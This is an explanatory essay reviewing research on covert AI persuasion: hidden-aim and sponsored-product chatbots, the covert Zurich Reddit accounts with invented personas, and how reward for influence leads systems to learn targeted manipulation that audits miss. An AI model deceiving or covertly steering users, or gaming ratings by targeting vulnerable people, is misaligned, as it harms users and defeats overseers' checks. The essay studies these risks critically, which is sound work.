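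This may be why the influence is so hard to notice. Bhat and colleagues found that writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. They did have the final say over each sentence, but the assistant's suggestions strongly influenced which considerations came up at all. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that participants in the Williams-Ceci experiments tended to judge the suggestions balanced, and most denied that the AI had influenced them. Warnings about possible bias did not noticeably reduce the effect.

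The researchers made these assistants one-sided on purpose. Bhat and colleagues call theirs an analytic extreme, chosen to make the process easier to see. An ordinary autocomplete tool would presumably be less biased, and people would mostly use it for routine writing, such as emails about meetings.

### An assistant with a hidden aim

A slanted summary is the same for every reader, but an assistant in conversation can adapt to the person it is steering, as the bank's assistant did in the loan example. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, set up conversations of this kind between GPT-4o and 233 participants. Each participant worked through three invented problems, which concerned either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, or emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend or criticism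 at work.

Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price up front and a costly subscription. The harmful responses to emotional trouble were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant for at least ten turns.

One version of the assistant was told to give unbiased help. A manipulative version had a secret target among the harmful options. Its instructions offered 100 points for steering the participant to that target, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The points appeared only in the instructions, and nobody trained the model on its results. A third version had the same target and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology. All three could see the participant's scores on a personality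 test.

When choosing purchases, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 60% with the version with the techniques, and 28% with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral assistant). For emotional problems, the figures were 42%, 42% and 13%, in the same order. Participants switched to the best purchase in 32% of cases with the neutral assistant, compared with about 5% with either of the others.

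The list of techniques made almost no difference. This agrees with Akbulut and colleagues, who found that a model given only a covert goal changed people's minds about as much as one also told to use manipulative tactics. A company would not need expertise in psychology to steer its customers, because it could just tell the model what to sell.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants directly whether they had suspected anything, but some mentioned it in their comments. For purchases, 13% noted signs of a hidden motive in the manipulative assistant, and 29% did in the version with the techniques. The techniques therefore seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful.

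The participants were choosing between unbranded products for an imaginary person with a fixed budget, so a bad choice had no real consequences for them. That makes it easier to defer to an assistant.

### Recommendations that someone has paid for

Companies have a clearer reason to steer chatbot users for commercial gain than to adopt any other hidden aim, because chatbots are expensive to run and advertisers will pay to reach their users. People can learn to skip a search engine's sponsored results because they appear in a set place, but a chatbot can advertise a product in the same sentence that gives advice.

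Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Participants searched a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and picked one they expected to receive. A computer had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

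Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and if so, which ones. Detection accuracy in the table is the average share of the books each participant named that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
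| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference, and none of the five models was significantly better or worse at it than the others. The labels and the warning lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which could be chance. Salvi and colleagues think people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't realise that it also applied to the chatbot's reasoning. Concealing the steering made it harder to detect but also weaker, because a chatbot that hides its persuasion can't use all its techniques. Even then, people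 chose sponsored books at twice the rate expected by chance.

The transcripts show that the models rarely invented facts. They described sponsored books more enthusiastically and at greater length, by 67 words on average, and linked them to tastes the reader had mentioned. They gave the other books a flat line or two, often with a caveat. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had hedged about the alternatives or passed over them quickly. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that much of the influence comes from how the models describe the unsponsored books, where a reader on guard against a hard sell would not be looking.

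Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third in every group kept the book. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine conviction, but the evidence is weak because most people in every group had already preferred the dollar. The catalogue came from lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so a reader steered to a sponsored title probably still got a decent book. The same steering towards a bad loan would do more harm, but borrowers might also be more careful.

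### AI accounts that pose as people

In the experiments so far, people knew they were using software. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView without the forum's users knowing. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view. The team described its methods and results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

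For each post, the system wrote sixteen replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner after around fifteen minutes. Some replies drew only on the post, while others also used a profile of the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from their last hundred posts and comments. The rest came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on comments that earned deltas.

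The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and the team analysed the 478 that remained after deletions. Ordinary commenters earned a delta about 3% of the time. The AI earned one 18% of the time with a profile, 17% without one, and 9% with the specially trained model. The profiles made almost no difference, and training on successful human comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive. The 18% and 17% rates put the AI in the top 2% of the forum's regular commenters.

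The team had to drop more than half the posts, which could distort these rates if people who had changed their minds were more or less likely to delete their posts. A delta can also mark a small concession. And the people on this forum had asked for counterarguments, so the accounts had a more willing audience than most propagandists do.

The team reported that no user raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators released. In 43% of them, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a nationality, a profession or a history of surviving some ordeal. In 65%, it appealed to first-hand experience, which no program could have had. Human commenters appealed to experience even more, but theirs could be true. Anyone could see and dispute the arguments, but the reasons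 to trust the person making them were invented, which makes the comments deception as well as covert influence.

The university's ethics committee had approved the project, and the team said that a researcher had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, but this evidently did not stop the comments from using invented life stories. The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and told the forum on 26 April. Users objected to the hidden automation, the false identities and the profiling of people who had never agreed to take part. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the site banned the accounts. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the preprint was taken down. Researchers cannot ethically repeat the experiment in the same way, although it was the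 most realistic kind of test of covert influence.

Most covert accounts struggle to find readers. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, intelligence agencies warned of foreign campaigns that increasingly relied on AI. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Some operations may not have come to light yet, but those that did struggled to reach voters, so the quality of their arguments had little chance to matter.

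### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

An assistant that people already use every day would not have this problem, so researchers worry more about a slanted chatbot than about a network of fake accounts. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested such an assistant in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing it. A comparison group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

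Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation had an effect close to the 20 points that Chen and colleagues measured for chatbots arguing about tuition fees. The participants could therefore be persuaded about this policy, which makes the stealth result hard to dismiss.

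The averages do not show why covert persuasion had only a tenth of the effect of open persuasion. Perhaps only one person in ten raised the policy and met the argument at full strength, or perhaps everyone raised it but a disguised argument worked a tenth as well as an open one. The bookshop experiment suggests that concealment weakens persuasion, but by much less than that, so the main reason is probably that few people raised the policy. The effect may also have faded, since an argument made in the second week had much longer to wear off than the open conversation did.

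Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. The same criticism applies to some of the covert experiments, which required participants to read about the Seattle strike or write about the death penalty. Few people do either in a normal week. The criticism applies much less to shopping and personal advice, because someone who asks an assistant for help choosing a book or a loan, or dealing with a quarrel, has already raised the subject. An assistant with a hidden aim can pursue it in every such conversation.

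The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot that quietly argues about a single political policy, and only when the policy comes up, does not change many minds in eight weeks. It also counts against the idea that small amounts of political influence reliably build up with everyday use.

A company or government that controlled a popular assistant could try to shift users' views on many policies. One point on each of fifty subjects might add up to a different political outlook, or the shifts might remain negligible. This experiment covered only one subject, so we can't tell which from its results. Even a single point is a million people for every hundred million users, though Jones and Bergen note that persuasion on opposing sides may cancel out. The stealth chatbot argued against what people already believed. Encouraging them further in a direction they already leaned could be easier, and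 harder to notice.

A user's relationship with an AI may matter as much as the message. Users can talk about their worries and opinions every day with companion apps, which play the part of a friend or partner, so a given subject would soon come up. They might also give more weight to advice from a companion they trust than to the same words from a general-purpose tool.

The stealth chatbot's designers also chose its tactic. A system rewarded for each opinion it changed could look for more effective tactics. It might learn to raise the subject itself, leave suspicious users alone, or recommend a different news source without mentioning the policy.

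## Why does rewarding a system for influence make the harm worse?

When a system is rewarded for changing people, training, rather than its designers, selects its tactics. Tactics that work become more common, even if the designers don't know what they are. This is why many researchers consider the harm gravest in such systems.

### From copying influence to searching for it

A model trained only to predict text learns methods of influence from what people have written. That text rarely shows which methods worked; a sales letter, for example, does not come with its sales figures. Even training on examples that worked may not help much. In the Reddit experiment, the version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed people's minds did worse than the versions without that training.

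Reinforcement learning on a human response works differently, because the system can learn tactics that no sales manual recommends. Suppose the bank in the loan example rewards its assistant whenever a customer signs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so similar customers get somewhat different replies, and some replies lead to more signatures than others. The training algorithm makes the more successful replies more likely, and the next round of variations starts from there. After many rounds, the assistant may bring up the employer's warning just when customers are most ready to sign. The assistant is rewarded for each signature regardless of why the customer signed.

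Training strengthens whatever gets loans signed, whether it is good argument or manipulation. If a clear comparison of prices sells loans, the assistant will learn to make clear comparisons. But the loan is a bad choice for some customers. Full and accurate reasons lead a borrower who can wait two weeks to the cheaper credit union. Replies that still get her to sign mostly have to work some other way, such as by leaving out the credit union or frightening her, and training strengthens the ones that succeed. The pressure towards manipulation is therefore greatest where the result is worst for the person. The bank's managers see only that the number of signed loans is going up, just as they would if the assistant had become better at explaining loans.

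The claim that such a system can find methods nobody wrote down needs qualification. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models on puzzle games in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stopped working and the player needed a hammer instead. Reinforcement learning taught the models to switch tools at the right moment, but only if they already did so occasionally. The models learned the switch in 21 of 30 runs when it made up 1 in 23 decisions in the original training games, but in none of 90 runs when it made up 1 in 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, the switch became even rarer because using the key still earned rewards.

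Whether the model learned to switch depended on how many groups of attempts included at least one in which it switched and won. With about 35 such groups, it had an even chance of learning to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that the model had seemed unable to learn.

So a method has to turn up by chance before reward can strengthen it. Familiar kinds of manipulation should turn up easily, because models have read so much of it, and new methods can develop from familiar ones through small changes. Runs with the same settings sometimes ended differently, so a company that trained one model without trouble cannot assume the next will be the same. In most runs, the model learned the switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none, and in one run it learned the switch for an obstacle on which it had never tried the new tool. If tactics for influencing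 people spread in the same way, an assistant could use what it learned from selling loans when giving advice about a marriage. But these were tiny models in an artificial world, and it is not known whether persuasion behaves like the puzzles.

### The person as a variable

The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let h(t) be the person's state at step t, including beliefs, moods, tastes and trust in the system. Let a(t) be what the system does at that step, such as the reply it writes. The person's next state depends on both:

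h(t+1) = f(h(t), a(t))

The function f describes how the person responds, and nobody knows it exactly. The system has a policy, which is a rule for choosing a(t) from what the system can observe. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward:

E[ r(h(1), a(1)) + r(h(2), a(2)) + … + r(h(T), a(T)) ]

Here r is the reward at each step and T is the horizon, the number of steps included in the total. Because r depends on h, the system can raise the total in two ways. It can find actions that suit the person as she is, or it can move her into a state in which its actions bring more reward. Both count equally in the formula. The system does not need to know f, because it can learn by trial and error which actions increase the reward.

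Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. A recommender can leave him alone, for a reward of 0, or show him conspiracy content, which he scores at −100. The content makes him a believer, and from then on he scores it at +100. Showing it at each of T steps therefore earns −100 + 100(T − 1), or 100(T − 2). Over three or more steps this total is positive, so the policy with the highest reward is to convert him, although he would have refused at the start.

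Once converted, Bob has no complaint. In another of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up happy with a bad diet. Her ratings would make the assistant appear to be doing a good job, because she no longer has the preferences that would have led her to object.

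It is hard to say which judgement should count instead. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers, including the person's judgement at the start, at each moment and at the end. Each either still rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that its best policy was often to do nothing.

### Long and short horizons

Changing a person usually lowers the system's reward at first, as it did with Bob, and raises it later. A longer horizon gives the system more time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which the person has two possible states of mind and cannot go back after changing. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influence becomes the optimal policy once the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon also allows slow methods, such as addicting someone through many recommendations.

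In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) used a simulation to show that an algorithm rewarded only for clicks can learn to change users' political views to get more clicks later. A standard learning algorithm recommended 30 political articles in a row to each simulated user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It first tested left-wing users' tastes, then recommended mostly right-wing articles for a while. These users rarely clicked on them, but the algorithm recommended them because they made the users more partisan. Afterwards, the users clicked on left-wing articles more reliably than they would have at the start. The algorithm did the equivalent to right-wing users, but not to the centrist user.

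The algorithm polarised the simulated users even though it could not observe their opinions, so it did not need any concept of polarisation. This happened only because the researchers had built the backlash effect into the simulated users, based on research on social media. The simulation shows that an algorithm will exploit this effect if it exists, but it does not measure how strong the effect is in real people.

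A short horizon still rewards manipulation that works immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the system less later. A system that counts only the current click will keep using clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would also count the lost trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The timing of the rating also matters. If Bob gave his score after the content had changed him, converting him would be rewarded within a single step. Much of the feedback on chatbots works this way, because people rate a reply after it has already affected them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that such feedback favours whatever feels supportive in the moment, often agreement and validation, even at the expense of the person's longer-term interests. A single exchange is also long enough for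 most of the tactics in the loan example, because the borrower can be frightened, hurried and kept from hearing about the credit union before she signs.

### Incentives that designers do not see

Designers can check whether a system has an incentive to change people by drawing a causal influence diagram, which traces the paths from the system's action to its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved in *Agent Incentives* (2021) that a system can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on one of these paths.

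In one example, a recommender's posts affect a user's opinions, and those opinions affect the clicks that earn its reward, so the recommender can increase its reward by changing the user's opinions. A proposed redesign instead rewards it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The user's opinions may still change, but the recommender gains nothing by changing them.

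The diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and drawing them requires knowing the causal relationships. Removing the incentive does not guarantee safety, because a system can still change people without gaining from it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) found this with a simulated recommender.

A system may also not act on an incentive until its training changes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied this with a game in which a system plays against its own previous move. Betrayal adds half a point to the current round's score but takes a full point off the next round's. The researchers set the system to count only the current round, so it should always have betrayed, and it almost always did.

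They then added an outer loop, which trained many copies of the system side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the systems often learned to cooperate, which in this game means giving up reward now to earn more later. The rewards for each move had not changed, but selecting among copies had brought out a long-term incentive that the short horizon had hidden.

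Krueger and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated news recommender whose articles could change users' interests and drive some users away. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a system may seem harmless only because it isn't yet capable enough to cause harm.

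Ordinary product development can work like this outer loop. Suppose a company trains its chatbot only on reactions to single replies, then tries several versions on the public and keeps the one that brings the most people back a month later. This choice favours any version that changes people in ways that make them return, even though training never rewarded this.

Some companies also train directly for long-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for later engagement at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. These rewards improved engagement and retention in live tests, and several parts of the service now use them. People may return because the recommendations are good, and engagement and retention figures cannot distinguish this from a change in the people themselves.

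### An invented example of a small target

A reward can favour manipulating a few people even if most people dislike manipulation. Suppose 98% of an assistant's users rate honest answers at 0.7 on average and manipulative ones at 0.4. The other 2%, who perhaps badly want someone to agree with them, rate honest answers at 0.3 and manipulative ones at 1.0. These numbers are made up, but similar ones would give a similar result.

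| Policy | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.692 |
| Manipulative with everyone | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.412 |
| Manipulative with the 2% only | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.706 |

Manipulating only the 2% of users earns the highest average rating, but the average rises by only 0.014, which would look like an ordinary small improvement. Manipulating everyone earns poor ratings, so a company that worried only about a generally manipulative assistant might wrongly think that its users' ratings protected it.

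The assistant does not need to be certain that a user is one of the vulnerable 2%. Manipulation gains 0.7 with one of them and loses 0.3 with anyone else, so it increases the expected reward whenever the chance that a user is vulnerable is above 30%. A turn of phrase about 21 times as common among the 2% as among other users would raise that chance from 2% to 30%. Nobody has to define vulnerability for the assistant, because the ratings already reflect it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models learned this kind of targeting from simulated users when only 2% were vulnerable.

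An audit could easily miss it. The chance that 50 randomly chosen conversations include none of the 2% is 0.98^50, or about 36%. An auditor would have to read about 150 conversations to bring that chance down to 5%, and even then might see only one or two bad ones and take them for isolated mistakes.

### An invented example of searching for the best message

A second example shows how much a system can gain by searching for the most persuasive message. Suppose it can write many messages on a subject, which shift opinion by an average of 3 points out of 100, and their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 100 such messages would shift opinion by about 5.5 points, nearly twice the average.

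It is hard to find out which message is the most persuasive, because people's opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the message. Suppose these individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points. If 100 people read each message, or 10,000 in all, the measured average for each message has a typical error of 2.5 points, which is much larger than the differences between messages. The message with the highest measured average would really shift opinion by only about 3.9 points on average. With 800 people per message, or 80,000 in all, the typical error falls to about 0.9 points and the top-scoring message's true effect averages about 4.9 points. This achieves three-quarters of the possible gain.

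An experiment with 80,000 conversations is very large for a laboratory that has to recruit and pay participants. The British study of nearly 77,000 people, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises, was about that size. A platform with 100 million conversations a week would reach 80,000 in about eight minutes, or in less than six days if only one conversation in a thousand was on the relevant subject.

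Choosing from a fixed set of messages soon brings little further gain. Under the same assumptions, the best of 10,000 would shift opinion by only about 6.9 points. Training can go further because it changes the messages the model writes. Once the model has learned to write messages like the best one, the next search starts from there.

Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, when they tried to make people return more often to Ash, their company Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. In simulated conversations, a scoring model picked the best of several candidate replies at each turn. Picking from 2 candidates raised the predicted chance that a user would return by 1 percentage point, and picking from 64 raised it by 3.7 points. A model trained on the preferred replies raised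 it by up to 7.7 points.

### Can AI systems get enough practice on people?

Current models get little practice at influencing real people. They learn about people from text and ratings, which may teach them to predict what someone will say but gives them few chances to try something and see the result. Sceptics argue that this will hold back persuasion even as other skills improve. Hiring enough people to practise on would be very expensive, and a simulated person may not react as a real one would.

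Training on simulated people does at least make models better at persuading other simulated people. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning in simulation made even fairly small models much more persuasive. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also probed the simulated person's belief during the conversation and used the result as a reward. The trained models did well even with simulated people not used in training, and they learned to find out what stood in the way of persuading someone before trying to address it.

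Results with simulated people don't establish that the skill works on real people. The simulated people are usually language models, so they may share weaknesses that real people don't have, and the system will learn to exploit those weaknesses in training. Nobody can probe a real person's beliefs in the same way, either.

A simulation built from real users' conversations may be a better guide. Zhu and colleagues compared their simulation with 16 live experiments on Ash. Where both showed a significant difference between two versions of the chatbot, the same version did better in both 86% of the time. When the company tested its trained version on real users for three weeks, with about 6,700 people in each group, the share who came back after seven days rose by 2.6 percentage points. So a system can do much of its training in simulation and still affect people. But the scoring model had already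 learned from real users, and it is easier to bring people back to an app than to change their convictions.

Large platforms also need simulation less than laboratories do, because their users already rate replies, click, buy and leave, and some write that an argument has convinced them. The lack of practice that sceptics point to depends partly on how much of this feedback companies choose to use in training. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 shows that companies have already used some of it.

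### Slow and noisy feedback

Lasting changes in belief are harder to reward than clicks or ratings. A company would have to ask people about their beliefs again months later. Many would not answer, and news, friends and other conversations would also have influenced them in the meantime. Even with perfect answers, it would be hard to tell which of a hundred AI replies had changed a person's belief.

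The work on Ash partly supports this objection. Zhu and colleagues found that return visits days later gave almost no information about which of several replies was better. Choosing replies by predicted return alone raised the simulated chance of return by 0.8 points. Adding quick signals, such as agreement, appreciation and signs of user insight, raised it by 1.5 points. A slow outcome that is nearly impossible to optimise directly is easier to improve through the quick reactions that tend to accompany it.

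Users' fast reactions can be the wrong thing to reward. Rewarding only the user's agreement achieved 95% of the 1.5-point gain. Signs of distress also became rarer in those simulated conversations, but the simulated users were writing shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were disclosing less, not feeling better. Someone watching only the distress figure would have thought that the chatbot was helping. The company used a broader mix of signals in the version it released.

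Noisy measurement can also make training fail in harmless ways. One of the training methods that Zhu and colleagues tried produced replies that collapsed into a repeated filler word but still received a high predicted return rate. The replies exploited a flaw in the scoring, which gives no power over people. This is likely to happen more often the more a reward relies on predicted reactions instead of real ones.

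The objection is therefore strongest when the aim is to change people's political convictions permanently. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effects they measured faded within months, and a reward for the opinion someone holds at the end of a conversation would not favour changes that last. The objection is much weaker when the aim is an action that a computer records at once, such as a purchase, a signature or another hour in the app.

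### Does the skill need the reward?

Another objection is that models may become very good at influencing people without being rewarded for it. The models that out-persuaded champion debaters were general-purpose assistants instructed to persuade, and Sabour and colleagues' assistant steered people to harmful choices with only a secret target in its instructions.

People disagree about how far AI's general skill will carry over to areas such as politics. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that skill at tasks with checkable results, such as programming, would carry over to politics or running a business, which nobody can practise in a computer simulation. Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expected fairly good transfer if developers trained on a wide variety of tasks, with some areas lagging behind.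 He added that AI could transform the world through research and engineering even if it was not especially good at politics.

If Greenblatt is right, models will become persuasive even if they are not rewarded for influence. The reward would still matter, because it also affects how a model uses that skill. Without it, a capable model can manipulate users, but nothing in its training favours doing so when they have asked for something else. A model rewarded for influence learns to manipulate whenever that raises its reward, with no instruction that an auditor could find. Its methods may also be harder to recognise, because general skill draws largely on ways of persuading that people already know, while training for influence could find others. This last point is mostly reasoning so far, because nobody has shown a trained system using a method of influence that people had never thought of.

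### When the argument applies

The argument is strongest when a system can measure how people respond, has many trials, stays in contact with the same people for a long time, and faces weak checks on its methods. A computer must be able to record the response. Because ballots are secret, a campaign's chatbot could learn only from what voters said they would do.

Whether a rare tactic becomes established depends on the number of trials. Suppose, in the 2% example, that the assistant produced a certain manipulative reply once in 1,000 conversations. A user would then reward that reply once in 50,000 conversations. If the assistant needed 35 such rewards to learn the tactic, a figure borrowed from the puzzle games only for scale, it would take 1.75 million conversations. A small firm might never reach that number, while the platform with 100 million conversations a week would pass it within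 three hours.

Long contact matters for tactics that work slowly, and it gives a system time to learn what a person is sensitive to, but it isn't essential, since a loan sale can be over in ten minutes. Weak checks allow a method to survive once training has found it. If the bank reviewed conversations with customers who had a cheaper option, and took away the reward when the assistant had hidden that option, the tactic would no longer be rewarded. If the bank checked only that every statement was true, the assistant would still be rewarded for hiding it.

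A companion app that earns money from the time users spend on it could meet all four conditions. A programming assistant rewarded only for code that passes automatic tests does not meet the first, because no person's response affects the reward. A model whose work is graded every day by the same human reviewers is harder to classify. The grades are measurable, and there are many trials and long contact, but the reviewers who check the model's methods are also the people whose judgement it could learn to influence.

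## What happens when a model is trained to change minds?

Several research teams have trained models specifically to change opinions, which directly tests the argument about reward. The teams that worked with real people did not use full reinforcement learning, and those that did replaced the person with a second language model.

### Training on real changes of opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, by far the largest conducted with people. They had 76,977 participants in total, but 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once. Most participants discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, which were instructed to persuade them without mentioning that aim. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.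 The researchers measured agreement on the same 100-point scale as in the contest with human experts, and again included a control group.

The second experiment used training data from the first to try three kinds of post-training. For one of these, imitation, the researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and personal details. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, then trained two open-weight Llama models, which anyone can download and modify, to imitate 9,270 of those conversations.

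Another method used a reward model. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, cut off at different points, to predict how far each person's view would eventually move. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and ratings of the conversation, which made it less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data. In the live conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, or 20 in the third experiment, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This repeats the search for the best message from the invented example each time the model replies, without training the persuading model itself. The third method was the same, except that the imitation-trained model wrote the candidates.

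Imitation added 0.3 points, which could be chance. The reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It helped the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion weights, the most, raising its effect from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Combining the two methods brought no further gain. Someone with modest resources could therefore make a freely available model as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the year before, without that model's safeguards.

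| Change | Gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Imitation training, Llama models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Reward model choosing replies, Llama models | 2.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to persuade with information, instead of simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
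| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

The reward model helped commercial models less, perhaps because their developers' training makes their replies more alike, leaving less to choose between. The puzzle-game experiments also found that selection is limited by the options available. Hackenburg and colleagues think their figures understate what the method can do, because all the candidate replies at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy.

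The largest gain in the table was between two versions of GPT-4o, the newer of which was much more persuasive. The two were about the same size and differed in post-training done by OpenAI, not the researchers. The details of that training are not public, and OpenAI may not have been aiming for this effect. Among commercial models as a group, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness.

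Personal information about participants helped little, whether the researchers put it in the model's instructions or used it in training, and the gain never exceeded one point. The information included participants' opinions and their reasons for them and, in the later experiments, their age, education and politics. The Reddit experiment also found almost no benefit from profiles. But both gave the model a short description of a stranger, and an assistant that has talked to someone for months would know far more.

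### More claims, less accurate claims

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to persuade with facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Two techniques that human campaigners use, deep canvassing (drawing out people's own views before arguing) and moral reframing (tying a position to their values), did worse than the simple instruction.

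To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Across conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues later found the same link in the contest with champion debaters.

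The reward model also favoured replies with more claims, although it was used only to pick the reply it predicted would change the person's opinion most. This is a mild case of optimising for a reward producing a tactic that nobody had specified. But it added only about 1.2 claims to each conversation with the Llama models, which at 0.3 points a claim accounts for roughly a seventh of its gain. The rest may have come from better claims, or from some other quality in the replies that the researchers did not measure.

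Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, scoring above 50. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. That version's accurate share was also 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation training raised it by 4.9 points but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

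The false claims may have helped to persuade people, or they may have been a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence that they were a by-product. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They also told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would work better than the truth, but this made it no more persuasive than telling it to inform. The second test is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

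In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the model became much less persuasive when the researchers told it to be accurate. The subject probably explains the difference. Someone arguing about rail fares or tuition fees can find plenty of true facts on either side, while someone arguing that aircraft spray mind-altering chemicals cannot. If so, false claims make a model more persuasive mainly when it has few true facts to support its case.

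### A smaller experiment with the opposite pattern

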